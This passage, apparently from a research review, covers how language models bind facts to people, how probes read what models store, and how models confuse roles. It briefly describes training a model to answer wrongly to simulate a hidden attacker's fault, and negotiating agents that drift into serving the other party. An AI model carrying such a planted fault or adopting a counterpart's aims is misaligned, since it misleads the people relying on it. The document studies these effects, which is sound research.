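The patches in these experiments made the three mechanisms point to different groups, which an ordinary question does not do. When a patch made two of them point to the same group, the model consistently gave that group's answer. An imprecise position signal should therefore cause few errors as long as the other signals are strong.

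If 20 guests announce their allergies in the dinner chat, a model is more likely to give the tenth guest the ninth or eleventh guest's allergy than the first guest's. It should make the fewest mistakes about the guests who spoke first and last. Zhou found a similar pattern in lists of up to eight facts. The addresses of later facts lay closer together, and the first fact was the easiest to reach.

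Names matter most in the middle of a list, because the lexical mechanism relies on them. If two guests in the middle are called Alex, the name in the question matches both, and information about their positions may be too imprecise to tell them apart. Another detail in the question can help, as it did for Feng and Steinhardt's two Carols.

The form of the question could matter too. Answering "What is Dana allergic to?" requires retrieving the last part of a statement, while answering "Who is allergic to peanuts?" requires retrieving the first, so the two depend on different mechanisms. A model could answer one correctly and get the other wrong, so a tester who asks only about named people would miss errors on the second kind of question.

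Long texts weaken both kinds of signal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the groups with sentences that mention nobody, up to 10,000 tokens in total. The lexical mechanism then had less influence on Gemma-2-2B's answers. The model's position signal became vaguer and almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except at the first group. In a long meeting transcript, the model would be most likely to mix up people who speak early but not first. The researchers suggest that this weakening may help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

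The balance between the mechanisms also depends on a model's design. All nine models in that study add position information at every attention layer. Some newer models vary it between layers or leave it out of the layers that can attend to the whole text. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching test on 22 open models and 29 tasks. The positional mechanism accounted for more answers than either of the others in all 13 models of the older design, while the lexical or the reflexive mechanism accounted for the most in all nine models of the newer design, which included versions of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Among answers that fitted one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5 72B and 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

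Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that were trained with the same settings but differed in how they handled position and attention. The models had to find the value stored under one of four labels, each four words long, such as "daughter-others-prop-sudo".

| Words shared between labels | Position information in every layer | Position information only in layers with a short view |
|---|---|---|
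| 0 of 4 | 97.0% | 88.2% |
| 1 of 4 | 90.8% | 73.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 84.6% | 57.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 70.8% | 52.6% |

The newer design did much better when the task was to return every value stored under a label (80.8% against 35.0%), since the model did not have to reject any competitors. The results in the table are more relevant to keeping people apart. A model that relies less on order should have more trouble with two colleagues whose names or job titles are nearly the same. This is still a prediction, because the labels were strings of random words and the models had only 665 million parameters.

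### Characters who know different things

Stories add a complication, because what a character believes can differ from what is true in the story. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied this with short stories about two characters. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other has done. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

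The researchers describe a recurring pattern they call a *lookback*. The model copies the same reference information to two tokens. The earlier copy serves as an address, stored beside content the model may need later, and the later copy serves as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the content to the later token.

To answer the question about Carla, the model uses two lookbacks:

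1. It numbers the characters, objects and drinks in order, so Carla is the second character, the cup the second object and coffee the second drink.
2. It copies Carla's number and the cup's number to the activations at "coffee", next to the number of the drink.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their numbers also reach the last token. Attention matches them to the numbers at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
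4. The model uses "second drink" as a new pointer, which leads back to "coffee" and retrieves the word. This is the *answer lookback*.

The best evidence for the two stages comes from patches at the last token. The researchers used a second story with different drinks and with the characters and objects in reverse order. Its correct answer was "tea", the first drink in that story. Copying the last token's activations from layers after the 56th into the original story changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so by then the last token contained the word itself. Copying them from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but not the correct answer in either story. The activations from those layers must therefore have contained "first drink" and no particular word.

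For the binding lookback patches, the researchers used a second story with the same two sentences in reverse order. They copied the activations at each drink in this version to the same drink in the original, which changed the numbers but not the words. In layers 33 to 38, this switched the answer from coffee to beer. Patching the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34 had the same effect, as long as the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the new numbers would have spread to the drinks too, and all the numbers would have matched again.

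In other stories, a sentence states that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Bob should then know that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model gives this sentence its own reference number and uses a *visibility lookback* to retrieve information about the person Bob observed. They took activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla and put them into one in which he could not:

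| Activations replaced | Layers at which "unknown" changed to the drink |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither replacement worked alone, but replacing both did. This is what we would expect from a lookback, since replacing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched. It is less clear what the visibility lookback retrieves. The results are consistent with it retrieving Carla's number, but the researchers say this can't be determined from stories with only two characters.

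These layer numbers come from Llama-3-70B, though the researchers also studied Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. They used 80 stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, so the experiments explain how it succeeds but provide little evidence about how it might fail. The characters' beliefs are also simple, since each character handles a different object and the two never disagree about what is in the same cup.

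Even so, the results suggest that a model can store one story with numbered parts and work out what each character knows by looking up who saw whom, without keeping separate lists of beliefs for Bob and Carla. If the visibility lookback fails, the model may leave out something Bob knows or attribute to him something only Carla knows.

### Facts that change

Everything so far concerns facts that stay the same, but in real conversations people change their minds, move house and swap shifts. A model could keep a record of each person and update it after every change, or it could leave the earlier statements as they are and work out the current situation when asked.

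In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what the boxes contain, then adds, removes or moves objects, as in "Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2." It ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last token. Probes trained to read which box each mentioned object was in had an accuracy below 0.3, against about 0.12 for guessing. Probes trained to read only whether an object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence reached nearly 0.9, against 0.5 for guessing.

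The last token therefore holds an answer for one box, with little sign of a record of all seven. Probes did not find the box's older contents in earlier layers, as they should have if the model had worked through the changes one at a time, a few layers for each. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant statements in parallel once it reaches the question.

A linear probe could miss a record that the model spreads over many tokens or stores in a more complicated form. However, *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, by Oh and Demberg (2026), reaches a similar conclusion through interventions. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The model then gets an instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R, followed by a question about what Box R contains.

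Oh and Demberg propose that the model leaves the original links in place and changes only the number it looks up. If the boxes have the numbers 0, 1 and 2, the swap acts as a rule ρ:

ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

The question is about Box R, which has the number 0. The rule changes this to 1, and the model retrieves the sock, the object that originally had the number 1.

If the model updated its record straight after the swap, the activations at the full stop of the sentence describing the swap should contain the new contents of every box. Oh and Demberg replaced these activations with those from a different version of the text and asked about each box in turn. This had an effect for only one box. Replacing the activations at the end of the question had a stronger effect, which was consistent across all three boxes. Some information about the swap is evidently present before the question,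 but the model mostly works out the contents of the boxes after the question is asked.

They also identified the parts of the model responsible for this. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. One group of these heads determined where the model attends. When the researchers copied the group's attention pattern from a text that required a different place, the score of the original text's object in that place rose by 6.79. In a control with different objects, the score of the other text's object rose by only 0.26, so the heads had passed on a location and hardly anything about the object.

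The heads appear to compare tags much as Feng and Steinhardt proposed. Shifting the tag in Gemma-2-9B's query made attention switch to the other pair in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random shift. Changing the keys as well made the tags match again, so the rate fell to 12%. In two Llama models, changing the keys did not cancel the effect of changing the query, and the keys seemed to carry most of the information. The models may therefore use the same general method but implement it differently.

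Both studies used boxes, and most of Oh and Demberg's tests involved a single swap. Models can learn to keep a running record under other conditions. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small model trained on Othello moves had a readable representation of the whole board. But for ordinary text about changing facts, the evidence suggests that models instead work out the current facts when they reach the question.

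### Errors from reconstructing the current facts

Removing a fact is harder than adding one, because the original statement is still in the text. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B handles an added object much like one in the original list. When the text describes an object being removed, the model marks the object's word with a "remove tag", which makes that object a less likely answer. The tag applies to the object everywhere, regardless of which box it was removed from. Erasing the tag at the object's word made the model name the removed object again, while erasing it at the box's number had no effect.

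The usual tests do not reveal this shortcut, because each object appears in only one box. The researchers therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which it should fail. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
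| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

In CodeLlama-13B, erasing the remove tag restored the missing object in 66% of the failures in the first situation and 73% in the second, so the tag was probably the main cause of those failures. Erasing it helped in only 24% of the failures in the third situation, where the correct answer also depends on the removal having come before the return, which the model can't get from erasing a tag.

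The second situation could also arise with people. Suppose that Dana and Marcus are both allergic to peanuts, and a later message says that Dana has outgrown the allergy. A model that attaches the change to "peanuts" instead of to Dana might leave peanuts off Marcus's list of allergies too. Tang and colleagues did not test examples about people, but nothing in the mechanism depends on boxes.

Reconstruction could also produce contradictory answers. If Alice and Bob swap seats, the model works out each person's new seat only when someone asks about that person. Without a shared record, it could apply the swap in one answer but miss it in the other, and so put both of them in the same seat.

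Models also have difficulty with long series of changes. Tang and colleagues could read from the activations at a box's number whether an object had been added to that box or removed from it, but the signal weakened with each further change. They suggest this is one reason models do better when they write out their reasoning step by step. Each written step restates the current facts, so the model has fewer changes to combine when it answers.

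## Probing experiments on what a model holds and what it uses

Suppose the context says that Dana is allergic to peanuts, but the model answers shellfish. The model may have lost the link between Dana and peanuts, or the link may still be in its activations without affecting the answer. A probe can help tell these cases apart because it reads the activations directly. If the model has lost the fact, it needs to be given it again, but otherwise it may only need help using it.

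Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) found in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* that linear probes could recover each entity's current properties from the activations of two early models, BART and T5. Changing those activations also changed the text the models wrote in predictable ways.

### Reading whole statements about named people

A probe trained to recognise "nurse" can detect that a text mentions a nurse, but not who the nurse is. Feng and colleagues solved this by combining ordinary probes with their similarity score, which measures how well the binding vectors at two tokens match. The resulting *propositional probe* produces whole propositions, such as WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

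Their passages describe two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The method has three steps:

1. Four probes, for names, countries, occupations and foods, examine the activations at every token. Each probe has one direction for every possible value, such as Italy or Japan. It picks the value whose direction fits the activation best, or nothing if no fit is good enough.
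2. For each country, occupation and food that the probes find, the method calculates the similarity score with each name.
3. It gives the attribute to the name with the highest score. If "Italy" matches "Carol" better than "Samuel", the output is LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

The study's 60 names and 71 attributes allow 4,260 statements, and the method can produce any of them without a separate probe for each.

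Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on template sentences like "Carol lives in Italy". They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the facts as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. For comparison, they asked the model itself about each person. The table gives the share of passages with all six statements right. It also gives the overlap, which is the number of statements found in both the output and the true list, divided by the number found in either.

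| Passages | All six right (probe) | All six right (model's answers) | Overlap (probe) | Overlap (model's answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Some of the probe's mistakes had nothing to do with binding. In the Spanish stories, the food probe identified the right pair of foods in only 58% of passages. The binding step was still essential. Replacing the binding subspace with random directions lowered the overlap on template sentences from 0.99 to 0.33, roughly the result of dividing the correct attributes between the two people at random. The probe did just as well when a long phrase separated a name from its country.

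### When the answer and the probe disagree

Feng and colleagues then looked for cases in which the model answers wrongly but the probe still recovers the right facts. In one test, they put the sentence "Always answer the opposite" before each passage. The model got all six facts right in only 7% of the template passages, compared with 98% for the probe. This shows that the instruction left the stored facts intact, but the wrong answers aren't really binding errors, because the model was following the instruction.

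In another test, researchers trained the model to answer questions about Spanish passages wrongly, to imitate an attacker who has hidden a fault in it. After the training, none of its answers were right, and the probe's overlap with the true facts fell from 0.78 to 0.68. Most of the facts were still readable, although the training had apparently disturbed some of them.

The third test concerned gender stereotypes. A passage might say that the nurse lives in Singapore and the CEO in Canada, and that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. The model had to complete "The gender of the CEO is". The researchers took the probe's answer to be whichever of "male" and "female" had the higher similarity score with "CEO". Both the model's answers and the probe's were worse when the passage contradicted the stereotype, but the probe's were much less biased.

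The paper's abstract describes the probe's readings as faithful in all three tests, which is too strong for this one. The researchers' explanation is that stereotypes influence both which gender the model binds to the CEO as it reads and how it later answers the question. A probe avoids only the second effect.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason for the first effect. In one of its passages, a technician referred to as "they" has had a bad day, and a customer referred to as "she" has slept well. The last sentence is about the technician again, with a blank where the pronoun should go.

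The correct pronoun is "they", but a model that repeats the most recent pronoun will choose "she", and one that follows the stereotype of a technician will choose "he". In six models, the researchers copied parts of the activations from one passage to another to find which parts changed the pronoun. They found parts for binding, recency and stereotype. The parts for recency were distinct, but those for binding and stereotype overlapped. If a model stores "this technician goes with *they*" in much the same place as "technicians go with *he*", a stereotype could easily distort the binding itself.

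A model can also have the correct pronoun available but output a different one. In Qwen2.5-7B, Trinley and colleagues switched off a single attention head that tended to copy the latest pronoun, and accuracy on 50 test passages rose from 46% to 90%. The model must have had the correct pronoun available in many of the passages it had been getting wrong.

They also took a formula that combines the three influences and fitted it to ten models. The similarity between its predictions and the models' probabilities ranged from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 means identical. Leaving out binding made little difference, and they conclude that recency and stereotype explain most of the behaviour. However, the measure is lenient because there are only three pronouns to choose from, and a formula that used binding alone still scored between 0.70 and 0.98.

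### Wrong answers with the right fact still readable

The tests with Spanish passages and added instructions deliberately provoked wrong answers. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) studied mistakes that models make without such interference, testing 16 open models with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. Each text listed eight pairs, followed by 64 random tokens as a distraction and a question about one pair. The pairs linked nouns to tasks, like "lamp: carry", so the study is about binding in general and not about people.

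The researchers trained a probe to read the correct task from the activations at the end of the question. They used a third of the trials to train it, a third to choose the best layer and the rest to test it. Choosing the best of dozens of layers on the test trials would have inflated the result.

The next analysis used only test trials that the model had got wrong. In these, the probe picked the right task about 32% of the time on average, 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from choosing among the eight listed tasks at random. The average covers 14 of the models, because the other two made too few mistakes to measure. Results ranged from 8% for the smallest model, Pythia-410M, to 65% for OPT-1.3B.

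The probe could have scored above chance by learning a general bias, such as towards the last task in the list. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept each list fixed and asked about all eight nouns in turn. The probe's reading changed with the noun in the question and matched the correct task 37 percentage points more often than chance.

In roughly a third of the failures, a probe can find the right answer that the model did not give. In the other two thirds the probe fails too, and the model may have lost the link or may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The average comes from fairly small models. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest, answered 98% of the questions correctly, and the study could not determine what happened in the other 2%.

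Disagreement between the probe and the model can signal that the model's answer is wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues measured how often a warning signal gives a higher score to a random wrong answer than to a random right one. This rate was 0.079 higher for disagreement than for the model's own confidence. But disagreement was not clearly better than a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over the possible answers, which requires no probe.

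### Repairing the answer

The same disagreement can guide a repair. Suppose the model answers "paint" and the probe reads "carry". The researchers had calculated the average activation for each task in the training trials. They now shifted the activation h at the end of the question from the average for "paint" towards the average for "carry":

new h = h + 0.5 · ‖h‖ · u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and u is the unit vector pointing from the first average to the second. If the probe and the model give the same answer, nothing changes. The method relies entirely on the probe's reading, so it can be applied without knowing the right answer.

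On a version of the task with six pairs and a longer distraction, the repair raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 32% to 75% in Pythia-1.4B but only from 25% to 29% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Shifting the activations by the same amount in a random direction repaired far fewer mistakes. This is good evidence that the model can use the information the probe detects, at least after an experimenter has amplified it.

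The repair also replaced some correct answers with wrong ones, because the probe sometimes misread a binding that the model had got right. Depending on the model, between 3% and 36% of the correct answers were lost. Even a perfect probe would not have solved the problem in every model. Shifting DeepSeek-Coder's activations towards the true answer repaired only 18% of its mistakes, so something later in that model must override the change.

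The probe's accuracy on failed trials was close to chance when a later instruction in the text replaced a noun's original task. This fits the evidence that models often work out changed facts when they reach the question instead of keeping an updated record. If that calculation fails, there may be no correct result for the probe to read.

### Restating a fact near the question

Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried a repair that changes the text instead of editing the activations directly. They inserted the binding that the probe had decoded just before the question. This raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average across six models. DeepSeek-Coder improved the most, from 28% to 69%, although shifting its activations had barely affected it. An instruction-trained version of OLMo-2-7B, the only model whose accuracy was already near the top, got slightly worse.

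Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, found a larger effect from restating the correct binding. In one task, the text sets KEY1 to "apple" and later sets KEY2 to "banana", with filler after each, and the model must then give the value of KEY1. The researchers made the task harder by scattering the competing word, here "banana", through the filler. With 1,024 tokens of filler after each key, Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 questions right. When they restated the correct binding every 128 tokens in the filler before the question, it got 399 right.

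In a second task, the text assigns one key several values in turn, and the model has to recall the first one. The table shows how much the benefit varied between models and tasks.

| Model | Task | Filler tokens after each value | Accuracy without restating | Accuracy with restating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Two keys | 1,024 | 0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | First value of one key | 1,024 | 0% | 76.3% |
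| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Two keys | 2,048 | 0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | First value of one key | 2,048 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | Two keys | 1,024 | 99.8% | 100% |

Restating didn't help Llama on the second task because the model had stopped answering with any of the possible values. Gemma hardly needed restating with two keys. The collapse in Qwen2.5-3B is therefore a weakness of that model under difficult conditions, and we shouldn't expect every model to forget a fact after a thousand tokens.

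Karim and colleagues used probes to test whether the correct word was still present when Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong one. With 256 tokens of filler, a probe at the last layer read the correct word in 74% of these failures, against about 2% for guessing. A probe halfway through the layers read it in only 8%, so the word became readable late in the computation. With 512 tokens of filler, the last-layer figure fell to 39%. At longer distances, more of the failures may come from a link that has become too weak to read.

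Restating a fact predictably helps because it puts the answer close to the question. Karim and colleagues reported no results for misleading or irrelevant restatements, so their experiment could not separate the effect of the content from that of repeating the format. Ravulapalli and colleagues ran such a control and found that accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when they restated a wrong task in the same format, so the content matters.

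In long group conversations, repeating "Dana is allergic to peanuts" shortly before asking for a menu should therefore make the right answer more likely. But if the assistant writes the reminder itself and attributes the allergy to Marcus, it could make the error worse. The benefit may be smaller in more natural text. In a task based on notes, with 2,048 tokens of filler, restating the fact raised accuracy from 43% to 60% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 82% to 100% in Gemma-2-9b-it.

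### Two people at one token

In the failures above, the model doesn't use information it needs. Bogdan and Lindsey found that, even when models answer correctly, they also hold information about people that they don't use for most purposes.

Researchers wrote 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters for a story. Each character gets four sentences that imply one of 15 traits, such as brave, patient or organized. For example, George breathes in time with distant waves and collects smooth stones, which suggests that he is calm. They recorded Qwen3-32B's activations in layer 45 of 64 at the full stop of each sentence.

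Bogdan and Lindsey wanted to know which characters' traits they could read at each full stop. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the activations at Bob's tokens might contain Alice's height, perhaps in a different form, as well as Bob's coolness. An ordinary probe has only one direction for "tall", so it could miss that form. They therefore designed a *multi-slot probe*, which has several classifiers for the same 15 traits. Each classifier can learn its own directions, and the researchers call each form a *slot*.

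A second part of the probe, the router, decides how much to rely on each classifier for a given character at a given token. For character e at token t, with activation h_t, the calculation is:

α = softmax(R_e · h_t)

z_k = W_k · h_t

prediction = softmax(α_1 z_1 + α_2 z_2 + … + α_K z_K)

R_e contains the router's weights for that character, and W_k contains the weights of classifier k. The softmax function turns scores into proportions that add up to 1. Each classifier scores every trait, and the router mixes these scores. Training adjusts the router and the classifiers together, without specifying what each classifier should specialise in.

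In the experiment with four classifiers, two took on clear roles. One read the trait of the character that the current sentence describes, and the other read the trait of the character described just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the *current-entity slot* and the *prior-entity slot*. If a text describes Alice and then Bob, the first classifier reads Bob's trait at Bob's tokens and the second reads Alice's.

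The weights of the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.11, so the model represents "this character is tall" and "the previous character is tall" along largely unrelated directions. Two traits with similar directions in one slot do not necessarily have similar directions in the other, so neither slot is a rotated copy of the other.

The probe read the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy. Earlier characters' traits were much harder to read, except for the first character's, which remained readable far into the text. Averaged over all characters and tokens, accuracy was 30% with one classifier, 47% with two and 56% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing. The activations at a single token therefore describe only a couple of characters well. Tang and colleagues likewise found no readable record of all seven boxes at the last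 token in Llama-3.1-70B.

### Which questions use each slot

To test whether the model uses the prior-entity slot, Bogdan and Lindsey ran interventions on shorter lists of six characters, each with a one-word trait. In their example, Zed comes first, followed by Alice (who is tall), Bob (cool), Carol (funny), David and Elaine. They tested four kinds of question, with 200 trials each.

| Question | Effect of changing Alice's tokens | Effect of changing what Bob's tokens contain about Alice |
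|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Shifted the answer | Shifted the answer |
| Do any neighbours in the list have opposite traits? | No clear effect | Shifted the answer |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Shifted the answer | Almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | Shifted the answer | None |

In one experiment, researchers made a second list in which Alice and Carol had swapped places, so that David came after Alice. They copied the activations at Bob's and David's tokens from this list into the original. The model then tended to answer "David", although Bob still followed Alice in the text. Copying keys had a stronger effect than copying values. This suggests that the model finds the answer by searching for the token whose prior-entity slot contains Alice.

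The question about opposite traits needed a different method, because copying Bob's activations from a list in which Alice was uncool might also have copied the model's conclusion that the two characters conflict. So at the word "cool", the researchers subtracted the direction for "the previous character is tall" and added the one for "the previous character is uncool". This made the model more likely to report a conflict.

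The last two questions concern one character at a time, and the model did not use the copy at Bob's tokens to answer them. When Alice was funny in the original list and the researchers copied in Bob's activations from a list where she was tall, the model was no more likely to find a tall character. Copying in Alice's own activations did change the answer.

A probe can read Alice's height at Bob's tokens, but the model can't use it there, probably because attention only retrieves what a query matches. "Is anyone tall?" appears to produce a query for "this character is tall". Bob's tokens contain "the previous character is tall", which points in a different direction, so the match is poor. The probe succeeds because its training gave it separate weights for that direction. The model rarely needs a query for that direction, because Alice's own tokens are still in the key-value cache.

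The separation may prevent errors. If both slots used the same direction for "tall", a search for the tall character could match Bob's tokens and return Bob's name. Bogdan and Lindsey did not test this possibility, but it suggests that a trait being readable at the wrong person's tokens does not by itself show that the model has confused the two people.

### Two people who share a verb's object

Sometimes a sentence leaves the model no separate place to look. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models these two sentences:

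"Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks."

In the first sentence, "food" belongs to both people but comes after both names, so the activations at "Alice" and "Bob" can't contain it. The model seems to need two links at "food" or at the full stop after it, one for Alice preparing the food and one for Bob consuming it. The word "drinks" needs two links as well.

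There are four possible questions: what Alice prepares, what Bob consumes, what Bob prepares and what Alice consumes. Guessing between food and drinks gives 50%. Now suppose that a model stores only one link at each word, for instance that Alice prepares food and Bob prepares drinks. It will answer the two questions about preparing correctly and guess the two about consuming. Its expected accuracy is then:

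(100% + 100% + 50% + 50%) / 4 = 75%

A model that never stores two links at one word could therefore score 75%, so only a score well above 75% indicates success.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made frequent mistakes, and the researchers report that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5 struggled too. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. These results date from early 2026.

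Most models had little difficulty with the facts themselves, scoring nearly 100% when each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." The models also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name comes after the food, so the model can store a separate link at each name.

Nobody knows how the two successful models do it, because outside researchers can't inspect their activations. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three possibilities. The models might combine each person and verb into one direction, such as "Alice prepares", and store both directions at "food". They might keep each person and verb together in a slot. Or they might avoid the problem by storing one link at "food" and the other at the full stop.

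The test also required the models to answer immediately. A model that can reason in writing first could split the sentence into "Alice prepares food" and "Bob consumes food", which are easy to process. So the weakness may rarely appear when models can reason before answering.

### Slots in a conversation

In a chat, a model might also reserve one slot for what the user says and another for what it says itself. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. They used the same probe with five classifiers.

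The current-entity and prior-entity slots appeared again, but no fixed "user slot" or "assistant slot" did. Another classifier did respond to who was speaking, a little like the word "my", which refers to a different person depending on who says it. During the assistant's turns, it read the traits of characters the assistant had described earlier, and during the user's turns, it read the traits of characters the user had described.

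Characters described by the user stayed readable for slightly longer, which was the only lasting difference between the two roles. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that training may have taught the model to base its replies more on the user's messages than the other way round.

In a final version, the assistant and the user each described themselves in one turn, with sentences such as "I wake at dawn without alarms". The results were nearly the same as for invented characters. Further tests on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B also showed no special treatment of self-descriptions. As far as this probe can detect, these models store the assistant's traits much as they store anyone else's.

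The evidence for the speaker-dependent slot is weaker than for the other two. This slot appeared only in conversations, and the arrangement differed between the Qwen and Llama models. The researchers also did not intervene on it, so it is still unknown whether a model relies on it to tell its own statements from the user's.

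## Experiments on confusing one's own facts with another's

Bogdan and Lindsey's probes suggest that a model stores its own traits much as it stores anyone else's. If so, it could confuse its traits with its conversation partner's, just as it confuses those of any two people. Researchers have measured such errors since at least 2022.

### Chatbots that took on their partner's role

In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2022) studied BlenderBot, a dialogue model from Facebook, after training it on conversations from a fantasy role-playing game. Before each conversation, the model received both characters' names, a description of its own character and a description of the setting. In one case, it played a kitchen helper talking to a hunter selling meat, and replied that it had no money because it was "just a poor hunter".

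People held 100 conversations with each version of the model and marked every reply that implied a mistaken identity:

| Version | Replies with a mistaken identity | Conversations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Human players, for comparison | 1.34% | 5.0% |
| Original model | 6.45% | 35.1% |
| Longer context | 7.35% | 38.4% |
| Longer context and training to identify speakers | 10.00% | 49.0% |
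| Best combination of remedies | 2.23% | 14.7% |

The original model's context held only the last 128 tokens, so it soon lost the character description. A context of 1,024 tokens kept the description available for the whole conversation but did not help the model avoid the mistake.

When trained to identify speakers, the model learned to pick the right character out of 427 candidates about 87% of the time, but it made more identity mistakes in its own replies. Penalising replies in the wrong character's voice during training did not reduce these mistakes either.

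The best version added an attention step that made the model reread the names and its character description, and a separate classifier that chose the candidate reply that best fitted the character. Together they cut mistaken replies by 65%, but the model still made mistakes in almost three times as many conversations as people did.

### Role confusion in newer models

Newer models make related mistakes, especially when they talk to each other. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of AI agents negotiate hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts, one acting for the customer and the other for the seller. Sometimes the customer's agent began to talk like the seller, which the researchers call *echoing*. This is broader than the error in the 2022 study, because an agent can adopt its partner's aims without claiming any particular fact about its partner.

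Echoing occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model. Across the three kinds of negotiation, GPT-5 echoed in 2% to 10% of conversations and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 64% to 73%. Reasoning before each reply lowered the average rate only slightly, from 37.7% to 32.8%. The first lapse came at turn 7.6 on average. When agents had to state their role in a separate field of every reply, the rate fell to about 9% in the GPT and Claude models tested. Restating a fact close to the question has a similar benefit.

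The labels in the conversation history matter too. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) simulated conversations between a client and an adviser with nine pairings of three models. With an ordinary history, human raters found echoing in 9% to 82% of the conversations they checked, depending on the pairing. When the researchers rewrote the history for each agent, labelling its own turns SELF and the other agent's turns PARTNER, the raters found no echoing.

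An automatic judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, so it probably raised some false alarms. Shekkizhar and colleagues also used an automatic judge, which agreed with human reviewers in 91.1% of sampled conversations. This makes the large differences between models credible but the lowest rates less certain.

Training can also introduce role confusion. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model trained to be less flattering sometimes answered as a character in the user's story. A second round of training, which rewarded answers in an assistant's voice, substantially reduced the problem.

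A model that plays a character also has to keep what it knows apart from what the character knows. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested this with scenes where the model can read something its character cannot hear or understand. In one scene, two mechanics mention in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion then asks the model's character, who knows no Spanish, what the mechanics said.

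Every scene has a twin with a different hidden fact. Zhang measures

net use = share of replies naming the scene's own fact − share naming the twin's fact

so that lucky guesses cancel out. Across 11 open models, net use was 66.7 percentage points for speech in a language the character doesn't know and 72.2 points for speech the character can't hear. Most of the models stated the character's limits correctly when asked out of character. In the foreign-language scenes where they did so, net use was still 68.4 points. They had linked the limitation to the right character but did not apply it when speaking as that character.

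Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed at or below 9 points in these tests. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, dropped from 26 points to 3 in the foreign-language scenes when it reasoned for longer. However, good performance could depend on incidental details. Net use in Gemma-4-31B rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data. The leaks stopped when the model's input omitted whatever the character could not perceive.

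### Two copies of a model with linked caches

In all these experiments, the other party's words reach the model as text. Some newer systems instead let one model read another's key-value cache. *Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026) tests whether a model that receives information this way can still distinguish its own instructions from the other model's.

The experiment uses two copies of the same model, each with a private card about choosing a delivery service. In Xu's main example, the copies are called Theta and Lambda. Both cards mention Robin, a colleague who takes no part in the decision.

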